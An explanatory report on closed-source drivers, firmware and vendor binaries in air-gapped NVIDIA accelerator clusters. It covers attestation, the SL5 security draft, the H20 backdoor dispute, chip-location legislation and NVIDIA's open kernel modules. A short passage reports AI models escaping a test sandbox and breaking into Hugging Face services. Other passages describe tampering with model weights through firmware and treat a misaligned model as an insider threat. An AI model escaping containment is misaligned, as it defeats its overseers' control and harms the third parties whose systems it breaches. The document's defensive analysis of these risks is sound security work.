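# Closed-source drivers, firmware and vendor binaries in isolated accelerator clusters

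## The closed code in an accelerator cluster

An accelerator cluster is a group of servers that train or run AI models on specialised processors, in most cases graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA. Fast networks join the servers so that thousands of GPUs can work on one model. The operator chooses the operating system and the training code, and can usually read the source code of both. The cluster also runs a good deal of software that the operator cannot read, because NVIDIA and its suppliers deliver it as vendor binaries, which are machine code supplied without its source code. Some of this software runs inside ordinary programs or the operating system. The rest is firmware, which runs on a device's own processors rather than the server's main CPU.

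Some operators also want an air gap around the cluster, meaning that it has no network connection to the outside and data crosses only on media the operator controls. They then depend on code from companies that cannot connect to the machines, and the machines cannot use those companies' online services.

### One server from the top down

A training program reaches the GPU through user-space libraries, the part of NVIDIA's software that runs inside ordinary programs. The CUDA driver library, libcuda, turns the program's requests into commands for the GPU. The cuBLAS library supplies the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the mode in which NVIDIA GPUs encrypt their traffic with the CPU, lists the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver among that mode's closed parts. *Open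 Source?* (cypherpunks2, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, adds the monitoring library libnvidia-ml. These libraries have no special privileges on the server, but they still have access to a program's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and data, because the program passes both to them as it runs.

The next layer is the kernel module, the part of a driver that runs inside the operating system kernel with full privileges. NVIDIA's driver documentation lists five. The main one is nvidia.ko; nvidia-uvm.ko manages memory that the CPU and GPU share, nvidia-peermem.ko lets network cards exchange data directly with GPU memory, and the other two serve displays. NVIDIA ships the modules in a proprietary flavour and an open one, whose source code it began to publish in 2022. Only the open flavour supports the Blackwell generation and later GPUs. The user-space components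 are identical in both. The operator of a current server can therefore read and compile the layer that has the most power over the operating system.

Much of the work expected of a driver happens on the GPU itself. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on NVIDIA GPUs since the Turing generation, initialises and manages the chip. It runs GSP-RM, a closed resource manager signed by NVIDIA. NVIDIA usually bundles this firmware with the driver, and the kernel module loads it onto the GPU at start-up. On the H100 GPU that Gu and colleagues studied, a separate Foundation Security Processor (FSP) helps check the firmware before it can run. Another processor, SEC2, verifies and decrypts incoming data when the encrypted mode is on, and copy engines move data in and out of GPU memory. The GPU board also stores its own start-up firmware, the VBIOS, in a flash chip.

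A network interface card (NIC) connects the server to the others over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a network type common in supercomputers. NVIDIA makes two families of NICs, ConnectX and BlueField, and uses both in its own servers, along with some Intel network adapters. NVIDIA's glossary for its rack-scale systems uses "Ncore" for both the main firmware of a ConnectX card and the small processor cores that run it. To keep up with the GPUs, a NIC has to read and write the server's memory without help from the CPU, so a fault or a hostile change in its firmware could also affect that memory, not only the network.

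The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate computer on the server board. Administrators use it to monitor temperatures and power draw, change start-up settings, install firmware and recover a machine that no longer boots. Some of this works even when the server is off. The BMC runs independently of the main operating system, so security software on the server does not monitor what it does. NVIDIA uses BMCs in its servers and gets some components from outside vendors. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own security researchers examined a common BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI) without the source code, working from a device image.

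Switches carry the traffic between GPUs. In an eight-GPU server, these are NVSwitch chips on the GPU tray. In larger systems, a whole rack of GPUs shares separate switch trays, which run NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based operating system. Each switch tray is itself a small server. Under NVIDIA's update guide for the DGX GB200, administrators update the switch's BMC, its programmable logic chips, its BIOS (the firmware that starts the tray's main processor) and the chips that check firmware before start-up, all before updating NVOS.

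| Layer | What it does | Supplier | Source published? | What control of it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA user-space libraries | Turn a program's requests into GPU work; supply the standard arithmetic | NVIDIA | No, for the main libraries | Reading or altering the weights, data and results of the programs that use them |
| Kernel module | Connects the operating system to the GPU | NVIDIA | Yes, in the open flavour | Full power over the operating system and its memory |
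| GSP-RM and other GPU security processors | Start and manage the GPU; check firmware; protect data transfers | NVIDIA | No | Control of GPU memory and of the GPU's own protections |
| VBIOS | Prepares the GPU board at power-on | NVIDIA | No | Interference with the GPU before the driver loads |
| NIC firmware | Moves data between servers, often straight to and from GPU memory | NVIDIA and Intel in NVIDIA's own systems | No | Copying or altering traffic; access to any memory open to the card |
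| BMC firmware | Manages the server remotely, even while it is off | AMI and other specialists; some server makers | Depends on the vendor | Changing start-up settings, installing firmware, restarting or disabling the server |
| Switch firmware | Carries traffic between GPUs and between servers | NVIDIA in its own systems | In part: NVOS has a Linux base | Dropping, copying or altering traffic that the endpoints do not encrypt |

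The table leaves out many other components that run firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, the July 2026 release for one eight-GPU server, gives firmware versions for parts from eight other companies: power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, PCIe switches from Broadcom, signal repeaters from Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel, and solid-state drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. It also lists the server's BIOS, several programmable logic chips, and a second management controller on the GPU tray. An earlier list for the same model, NVIDIA's *Version 25.02.6*, also covers the ConnectX-7 cards for the cluster and storage networks and a BlueField-3 card. A power supply's firmware has far less reach than GSP-RM, but an operator who wants to know what runs in the cluster has to start from a list this long.

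In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed that an attacker working from one of these layers could change the weights of a running model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) names NVIDIA as its partner in the demonstration. According to 何's (2026) report from Taipei, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The change took less than a minute and the user noticed nothing. Eclypsium also warned of subtler attacks, such as making a coding model pick an unsafe software dependency. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes the host machine, with its kernel and graphics drivers, as the easiest target.

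NVIDIA replied that the industry knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. That is a reasonable answer for an intruder who arrives through another device, but a weaker one for hostile code in the layers that set up those protections, because firmware that can turn them on can also leave them off. Eclypsium sells products for this kind of risk, so its framing calls for some caution. However, it says the problem is not specific to NVIDIA hardware, and nothing in the layout above suggests otherwise.

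### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

Operators who cannot read a binary can still check where it came from and whether anyone has changed it. The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Operators also need a trustworthy record of the correct hash to compare against.

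A code signature provides such a record. The vendor hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly these bytes. A faulty or malicious file also passes this check if the vendor signed it.

Secure boot checks signatures as a machine starts. Each stage verifies the next before running it, beginning with a root of trust, which is fixed hardware or code that the machine relies on without checking. On an accelerator, the manufacturer normally sets the first public key in the chip, which prevents both intruders and the chip's owner from installing altered firmware.

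*Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023) explains that if any link in the secure boot sequence fails to enforce its check, everything after it is suspect. The operating system can't be trusted to report the failure, because a compromised one can return whatever answer suits the attacker. Attestation relies on the root of trust instead. During start-up, the device records measurements, which are hashes of its firmware components and settings, and signs a report of them with a key that the operating system cannot reach. A verifier compares the report with the vendor's signed list of expected measurements, the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). In NVIDIA's confidential-computing service, this comparison comes before the machine receives any secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model. NVIDIA's usual procedure relies on online services, so an isolated operator has to arrange it differently.

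A match shows that the device started the firmware the vendor listed. The operator still can't tell from it what that firmware does, because the RIM contains hashes and no description of the firmware's behavior.

### Who wants an air gap, and the SL5 draft

Governments have long kept their most sensitive computers off outside networks, and they now want to run AI on them too. In June 2026 the software company Palantir introduced an offering that lets US agencies run NVIDIA's Nemotron models in air-gapped environments (Mitchell, 2026, *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*). The agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

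A further reason to isolate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, is that the model itself may try to get out. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. A later update put the number of compromised services at four. The environment was a sandbox, which restricts what a program may reach but leaves physical connections in place. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, argued that such tests now need a true air gap because agents will probe each layer of containment for a way to the next.

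The most detailed public plan for isolating a frontier developer comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. The task force intends to produce a technical standard, a roadmap and working prototypes, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. The term Security Level 5 (SL5) comes from a 2024 RAND Corporation report on protecting model weights and means security that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable state attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft, version 0.1 of March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features, and adds them to NIST SP 800-53, an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The draft's acknowledgements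 include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

Its threat model assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. They spend years on one operation, with a budget of up to $1 billion, and can draw on state infrastructure and on access built up over decades. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to automating AI research. They want to protect its model weights, its research software, and the inputs and outputs of its models against sabotage as well as theft. The attack routes they list include supply-chain compromise, insiders, break-ins, network attacks, side channels (leaks through such things as timing or radio emissions)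 and inputs that manipulate a model. They also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but leave measures specific to it for later versions.

The network in the draft has two levels. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. It may extend over several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link has at least two encryption devices in series, from different makers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Researchers work in this outer network, and models can run experiments there in confined environments, using code that has not passed full human review.

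The Weight Enclaves inside it hold the systems that need direct access to the protected weights for training, inference (running a finished model), fine-tuning or research into a model's internals. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network links one enclave directly to another. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Model weights are very large and most useful outputs are small, so a low enough limit makes sending the weights out impractical, even for an attacker who already controls software inside. Anything too large for that limit has to leave on encrypted physical media.

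An enclave may run only tested and signed software from an approved list, and nobody may write code there interactively. Accelerators must also check a signature on every piece of code, including the small programs that carry out single mathematical operations. The manufacturer must sign the firmware, and an accelerator must refuse any other firmware, even from someone with full control of the host server. Thiergart and colleagues explain that firmware implements all the other protections, so an attacker who can modify it can turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

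### Trust and maintenance

That rule keeps outsiders away from the firmware and leaves the manufacturer in control of it. The operator therefore has to trust privileged code that it cannot inspect, in the part of the cluster that holds the weights. Testing is supposed to help, but the checks that the draft adds cover counterfeits, component origins, configuration settings and physical condition, and none of them involves reading the code. The underlying NIST text mentions source review and binary analysis, but as methods that a product's developer might use. The draft also calls for operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for instance to see whether the chips reject unsigned firmware. This is a sensible test of the signature check, but it doesn't show what the signed firmware does once it is running.

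Outsiders know little even about which processor inside the GPU does what. Gu and colleagues could add logging to the open kernel modules, but for the closed libraries they had to substitute modified files and watch from outside, and they could not directly observe the firmware on the chip. According to an NVIDIA conference talk, the FSP switches on the encrypted mode and produces attestation reports, but according to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 does. The researchers could not settle the exact details, and noted that for security it makes no difference which of two trusted processors does the job. That is right under their threat model, in which NVIDIA's hardware and firmware are assumed to be trustworthy. An operator facing the SL5 attacker, who can also attack through the supply chain, may not want to make that assumption.

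Maintenance is difficult because only the vendor can fix this code, and an isolated cluster has no connection to the vendor. An operator who learns of a flaw in GSP-RM cannot correct it, because the GPU would not load the operator's corrected version. NVIDIA has to supply the fix, and someone has to carry it into the cluster. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide* directs customers to its Enterprise Support Portal, a website, for both the firmware packages and the update tool. These updates can even change the keys that a server trusts at start-up. The July 2026 release for the DGX B200 added a newer Microsoft key to the secure boot settings, under NVIDIA's signature.

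The layers also cannot be updated independently. Anyone who compiles the open kernel modules must use exactly the same version as the rest of the driver. In its setup guide for a current NVIDIA-based server, Cisco lists driver 580.173.02, CUDA 13.0.3 and ConnectX-8 firmware 40.47.2526 as parts of one configuration, and tells customers to check compatibility before installing anything, since it can change. Fixing one component may therefore require bringing new versions of several others into the isolated cluster, each a binary that the operator cannot read. NVIDIA estimates that installing the July release takes about 85 minutes for the motherboard side of one DGX B200 if the parts update in sequence, plus about 11 minutes for the GPU side. New firmware for some of the security chips takes effect only after someone cuts the power to the whole machine.

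## Three views on running code that cannot be read

People have proposed three main ways to handle closed code in an isolated cluster. Some would rely on the vendor's signatures, attestation and testing (vendor trust). Some would run only code that the operator or an independent party can read and build (readable code). Others assume that closed code may be hostile or flawed and try to limit what it can do (containment). An operator can combine these, as the SL5 draft does, but each depends on different assumptions about the vendor and the attacker.

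### The H20 dispute

The best-known public defence of vendor trust came from a dispute between NVIDIA and the Chinese government. NVIDIA designed the H20 GPU for the Chinese market and launched it in 2023, after the US government had banned exports of the company's more advanced chips. The US extended the ban to the H20 in April 2025, then allowed sales to resume in July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the chip had backdoors (hidden ways into a system). According to Qian's *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (2025), the regulator was worried about a US proposal to add tracking and positioning functions to advanced chips sold abroad.

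The regulator also raised the possibility of kill switches, which would let someone disable the chips remotely. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* notes that the regulator relied for this on AI experts it did not name. Neither Qian nor heise online mentions any technical evidence for the accusation. NVIDIA denied it the same day, and its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a longer reply in August.

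### Vendor trust

In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes that the company's GPUs contain none of these things and never should. His main reason is that an attacker who finds a backdoor gets the same access as the government or company that wanted it. NVIDIA's GPUs are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as in data centres, so the damage could be widespread.

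Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption but gave the government a way to recover the keys. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with the system, and the mere existence of government access made users trust it less.

Reber wants customers to rely on internal testing, independent validation and compliance with security standards, with enough layers of protection that no single flaw brings the system down. When researchers find a flaw, the vendor should fix it, as the industry did with Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in CPUs. He does not object to software that monitors GPUs or reports faults if the customer knows about it and agrees to it, but he does object to hardware controls that the customer cannot remove.

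Reber leaves out some arguments for this view. The operator has to trust NVIDIA for the chip anyway. Thiergart and colleagues point out that anyone able to modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections, and reading the firmware's source code would not reveal it. Trusting NVIDIA for the firmware too may therefore add little risk. NVIDIA also knows its own design far better than any customer could, and a proven backdoor would cost it sales worldwide. If the company is honest and careful, the remaining task is to keep everyone else's code off the GPU, which signatures do.

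However, firmware, unlike the chip itself, can be changed after the sale. A backdoor in the silicon has to be planned long in advance, probably without knowing which chips will go to which customer, while anyone who controls the signing key can prepare firmware for a particular customer at short notice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses this kind of control as a regulatory tool. It suggests that it may be possible to modify the firmware of existing accelerators so that the chips keep running only if the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. Even if Reber's denial is true of every chip NVIDIA had sold by August 2025, the company could therefore still add a kill switch later. An air gap helps against a switch that waits for an outside signal, but not against an authorisation that expires.

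The denial also covers only deliberate backdoors. Reber argues that a secret entrance is dangerous because attackers can find it, which is equally true of one a programmer left by accident. He mentions independent validation but not who carried it out or what they found. His statement will reassure an operator who already trusts NVIDIA, but the Chinese regulator had no obvious reason to accept it, since NVIDIA was both the accused party and the only one able to inspect all of the code.

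### Where the US location bills stand

The proposal that worried the Chinese regulator has moved much closer to becoming law. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, 2025). They wanted makers of AI chips to include technology that verifies a chip's location, because smugglers were getting export-controlled chips into China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill's record at wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the effort had gained urgency a week before the vote, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

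The amended bill would let the Commerce Department choose which "chip security mechanism" to require, and it need not be a tracker in the chip. Under the definition quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, which covers chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, thinks a year is far too long and wants inspections at random times so that smugglers cannot prepare for them.

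The department's choice matters a great deal for an isolated cluster outside the United States. A remote check can estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away. A chip without a network connection cannot answer, so its owner would have to accept inspections or some kind of inventory. If the department chose firmware, NVIDIA's closed code would gain a function ordered by a government, and operators could not directly check that it did nothing else. The passage that Rehman quotes calls only for a way to verify whether chips have gone to a forbidden destination, not for a kill switch, which is what Reber mainly wrote against.

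Industry statements conflict on whether remote checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later told *MIT Technology Review* that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

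NVIDIA has since begun checking locations itself. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays. Customers know they are running the tool, which meets one of Reber's two conditions for acceptable software. The other is that they consent to it, which means less when NVIDIA requires them to use it.

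The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They would also attach two other export bills, one of which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chinese government denounced the plan in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it, according to a Politico story quoted by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed before the defence bill's release. Faisal expected that release within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

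As of 4 December, the location requirement was not yet law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass.

### Readable code

Free-software developers have long argued that people should not have to trust a vendor's account of what a program does. The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software includes the freedom to study and change a program, which requires the source code. Linux kernel developers apply a milder version of this principle. The kernel marks itself as "tainted" when it loads a proprietary module, and developers may decline to investigate crashes on such a system because they cannot see what the module did. Open-firmware projects such as coreboot and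 OpenBMC extend the principle to the code that starts and manages a server.

Open-source code has practical advantages in an isolated cluster, even if the vendor is honest. People with no stake in the vendor can look for flaws and publish what they find. An operator who learns of a flaw can repair it without waiting for a new binary from the vendor. If the vendor goes out of business, drops support or comes under pressure from a government, the operator can still maintain the code.

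These advantages require more than published source code. The operator has to compile the code or obtain proof that the delivered binary came from the source that someone reviewed, which is called binary equivalence. Some vendors let selected customers read source code in review centres, but customers who cannot compile that code still need the proof. The hardware also has to accept the compiled code, and NVIDIA's GPUs would reject firmware that the operator built, even from the same source. Someone competent also has to read the code, which is a lot of work for a large driver.

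Petrie and Aarne argue for openness in a setting where trust is especially scarce. They want AI developers to be able to prove how they use their accelerators, for instance under an international treaty, without revealing how they build their models. A domestic regulator might rely on a cloud provider to check this, but rival countries may not have an organisation that both would allow to look so deeply into their AI programmes. Petrie and Aarne propose a device to do the checking, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It has an auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and a secure enclosure that reveals or responds to physical tampering.

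Under such a treaty, the developer may fear that the device contains a backdoor for surveillance or control, while the other side may fear a deliberate flaw that lets the developer get around the rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the design to be open source and third parties to be able to verify that each device works as expected. They also propose that the processor accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties have approved it. NVIDIA alone currently decides what its GPUs will load.

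The H20 dispute shows why an open design could be useful. NVIDIA told the Chinese regulator that the chip had no backdoor but could not prove it, because only NVIDIA could read the code. With an open design, they could at least have examined it together.

For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne recommend putting an open processor on the path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator, rather than opening the whole chip. The checks then do not depend on trusting what happens inside it. A modified network card could perform these checks, and a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer might be able to build it. This seems the most useful part of the proposal for an operator of closed GPUs, because a small open component is much easier to review than all of NVIDIA's firmware. However, the component can only check what passes through it, and would not show whether the GPU's calculations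 were correct.

Building such checks into the accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stopped being useful for frontier AI. If manufacturers had started when the paper came out in April 2025, the transition would have finished around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Changing the firmware of existing chips would be faster, but auditors might find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a processor designed for inspection.

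The SL5 draft also allows for readable code through SA-20, a control from the NIST catalogue. SA-20 requires an organisation to reimplement or custom-develop critical components, which the organisation specifies itself. NIST intends it for components that an organisation cannot trust and cannot adequately protect in any other way. Thiergart and colleagues apply it where the supply-chain risk is "unacceptable", and they want the operator to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can continue to maintain the component.

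They leave the space blank. GSP-RM would be an obvious candidate to fill it, but under the draft's rule on manufacturer-signed firmware, an operator who rewrote GSP-RM would need NVIDIA to sign the replacement. Both rules can be met if NVIDIA agrees to sign code it did not write, or builds a chip that recognises a second key. An operator would have to negotiate this long before buying. Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers have to raise their security requirements while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, because they cannot influence the design afterwards.

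Under NIST's text, an organisation that has no alternative supplier and chooses not to rewrite the component can add other controls, such as closer auditing and tighter restrictions on access to source code and system tools. This is probably the realistic reading of SA-20 for most operators of NVIDIA hardware, and it brings them back to limiting code they cannot replace.

### Containment

An operator can contain a GPU without knowing whether its vendor is honest. A GPU with no outside connection cannot report its position or send out a model, whatever its firmware contains. The Chinese regulator could not tell whether NVIDIA's denial was true, but a Chinese company that kept its H20s behind a well-run air gap would have had less to fear either way. Containment also protects against ordinary flaws, which are probably more common than deliberate backdoors.

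The SL5 draft follows this approach with its air gap and its hardware limit on how fast data can leave the Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues treat monitoring as an extra layer, because the speed limit still holds when nobody notices the attack. A terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave through a connection of one megabit per second, and about two and a half years at a tenth of that speed. The draft leaves operators to set the limit according to the size of their models and the attackers they expect.

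A low limit is workable only if the operator also keeps legitimate traffic small. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the enclave remove a model's intermediate reasoning before passing on an answer, or send combined results instead of raw data. The limit protects the weights better than it protects smaller secrets. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and a description of a new training method could fit on a page, so both would pass through almost any usable connection. Sabotage doesn't require any outgoing data. An attacker who altered the weights of a running model, as Eclypsium demonstrated, would do the damage inside the boundary.

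The draft therefore requires each accelerator to act as a security domain separate from its server. The accelerator must be able to block the server's access to its memory, and even someone with full privileges on the server must not be able to override the block. The accelerator blocks access before decrypting incoming data, and encrypts the results before restoring access. An attacker who had taken over the operating system, or a hostile kernel module, could then read only encrypted data.

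Current products do not fully provide this. Thiergart and colleagues write that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a protected environment in the server's CPU for memory isolation and for checking code, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both. They also note that vendors do not claim that their commercial designs resist physical attacks, and they list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. The delay matters for the task force's larger plan because IST wants US labs to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the right hardware is already in their data centres.

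Even if this kind of barrier worked perfectly, an attacker on the server could take several approved operations, each harmless alone, and run them in an order that leaks data. One remedy the draft mentions comes from Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that tasks run in an approved sequence. The other is to merge many operations into larger programs and verify that these do not leak data, either alone or together. Operators could do this without the manufacturer's help, but their software would be more complicated.

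These measures protect the accelerator from the server, but they depend on the accelerator's own firmware. Thiergart and colleagues rely on the vendor for this, requiring manufacturer-signed firmware and attestation before anyone sends the accelerator sensitive data. Accelerators that work together must also verify each other's identity without relying on the server, and the operator must keep checking attestation while the system runs, with logs that reveal tampering.

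This combination makes sense against an attacker who breaks into the server, because the signature check stops them from replacing the firmware. It helps less if the attacker has obtained the manufacturer's signing key or placed someone inside the company, because hostile firmware could then pass both checks and switch off the memory barrier. The protections outside the GPU (the missing network connection, the limit on outgoing data and the physical security of the building) could still stop the weights from leaving, but they could not prevent the firmware from corrupting the model.

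### What the evidence has to settle

Some of the disagreement comes from how much risk people will accept, and evidence will not resolve that. The rest depends on factual questions:

- How much of NVIDIA's software can outsiders now read? If the published kernel modules mostly pass requests to closed firmware, reading them reveals little about how the GPU behaves.
- What do signatures and attestation prove without a network connection? Vendor trust works in an air gap only if the operator can recognise withdrawn certificates and outdated firmware offline. Its record matters too: stolen signing keys and serious flaws in properly signed code count against it.
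- How much can skilled people learn from a binary without its source code? If they can find most serious flaws, an operator can check the vendor's work and has less need to demand the source. A well-hidden backdoor is a harder test than an ordinary programming mistake.
- Can anyone replace the closed parts and keep the performance for which the operator bought the hardware? If not, readable code remains something to ask of manufacturers, and an operator with a cluster to run this year has to choose between the other two approaches.
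- How well does an air gap hold, and what does it cost? Updates still have to come in on physical media, which attackers can use as well. Isolation also slows down patching, so the operator may be protecting a system that has more known flaws than a connected one.

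## What NVIDIA has opened since 2022 and what stays closed

Until May 2022, outsiders could read very little of the software that ran NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs on Linux. Most of the kernel module was one large precompiled object, supplied without source. NVIDIA wrapped it in a thin layer of source code so that customers could fit it to their own kernels. According to the developer blog threedots.ovh, NVIDIA had also obfuscated the names inside the object to hinder reverse engineering (working out what code or hardware does without its source or design). The alternative was Nouveau, a free driver that outside developers had been writing since 2007 by reverse engineering the GPUs.

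### Nouveau and signed firmware

Nouveau's code was public from the start, but from 2014 on the driver could not make full use of new NVIDIA GPUs. In September of that year, NVIDIA's Andy Ritger (2014) warned the project in *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security* about a change in the Falcons, small processors inside the GPU. Starting with the Maxwell generation, some of the chip's functions would be available only to firmware that NVIDIA had signed. Ritger called the set of restricted functions "pretty small" but expected it to grow, and suspected the decision would be unpopular.

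Most of the trouble came from two pieces of firmware. One switches the graphics engine between programs, and without it the GPU cannot accelerate 2D, 3D or video. The other manages power, and without it a driver cannot control the fans or change clock speeds efficiently. According to a 2016 *Status Report* by Nouveau developers, NVIDIA released signed graphics firmware for second-generation Maxwell in February 2016, more than a year after the first of those GPUs. According to *Nouveau Status update*, a 2017 talk at XDC, the X.Org graphics developers' conference, the wait was about a year for most of the next generation, Pascal. The power-management firmware was still missing.

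An NVIDIA GPU starts at a low clock speed and relies on software to raise it, which developers call reclocking. A card that stays near its starting speed is of little use to anyone who bought it for performance. In *nouveau*, a 2022 conference talk, Red Hat's Dave Airlie said that the lack of reclocking made it hard to justify working on the Nouveau driver at all. Nouveau had one full-time developer, the signed start-up sequences took a lot of time, and only NVIDIA could really debug them.

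The developers of Nouveau, the free driver, still see "little hope" of reclocking on second-generation Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs. Reclocking works on Turing and later because Nouveau loads NVIDIA's closed GSP firmware, which sets the clock speeds.

### The releases from R515 to R620

NVIDIA released open-source kernel modules in May 2022 with the R515 driver series. Users can choose the MIT licence or version 2 of the GPL, both of which allow them to modify and redistribute the code. In its announcement, NVIDIA called the modules ready for production on data-centre GPUs of the Turing and Ampere generations. On GeForce and workstation cards they were only alpha quality, and users had to set a special option to try them. Cluster operators still had to select the open modules themselves, because NVIDIA's installer picked the closed ones by default as late as R525.

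In 2024, the R560 driver release made the open kernel modules the default. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) reports that by then the open modules matched or beat the closed ones in application performance. NVIDIA recommended them for every generation from Turing to Hopper, and the Grace Hopper and Blackwell platforms required them.

A company engineer gave a more practical reason in NVIDIA's *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a forum thread from before the release. NVIDIA had been testing the closed modules, the closed modules with the GSP in use, and the open modules. Running every test plan on all three configurations was expensive, so it made sense to concentrate on one and steer users towards it. This is reassuring to anyone worried that NVIDIA might close the code again, since going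 back would cost it money.

According to NVIDIA's current documentation, some features also require the open modules. One is Confidential Computing, the encrypted mode that Gu and colleagues studied, so an operator who wants the GPU to protect data from its own server has to run the open code. Another is GPUDirect Storage, which moves data between storage and GPU memory without passing through the CPU's memory. The open modules have small disadvantages compared with closed modules running with the GSP turned off. The GPU takes longer to initialise and to enter or leave power-saving states, and it sometimes draws slightly more power. These differences should not matter for a training server that stays on for months.

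NVIDIA is phasing out the closed modules. Its *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* lists R580 as the last series to support Maxwell, Pascal and Volta, the generations that cannot use the open modules. In September 2026 NVIDIA stopped providing closed modules in its RPM and Debian packages, the formats that most Linux distributions use. In NVIDIA's *615 release feedback & discussion*, a user who had installed an empty driver package asked whether the closed modules had gone. NVIDIA replied that from R615 there would be only open modules, and that older hardware needed R580. Other users pointed out that the documentation still offered both kinds and described turning off the GSP as an option. An isolated operator working from a saved copy of that documentation could easily plan for a choice that the new packages no longer provide.

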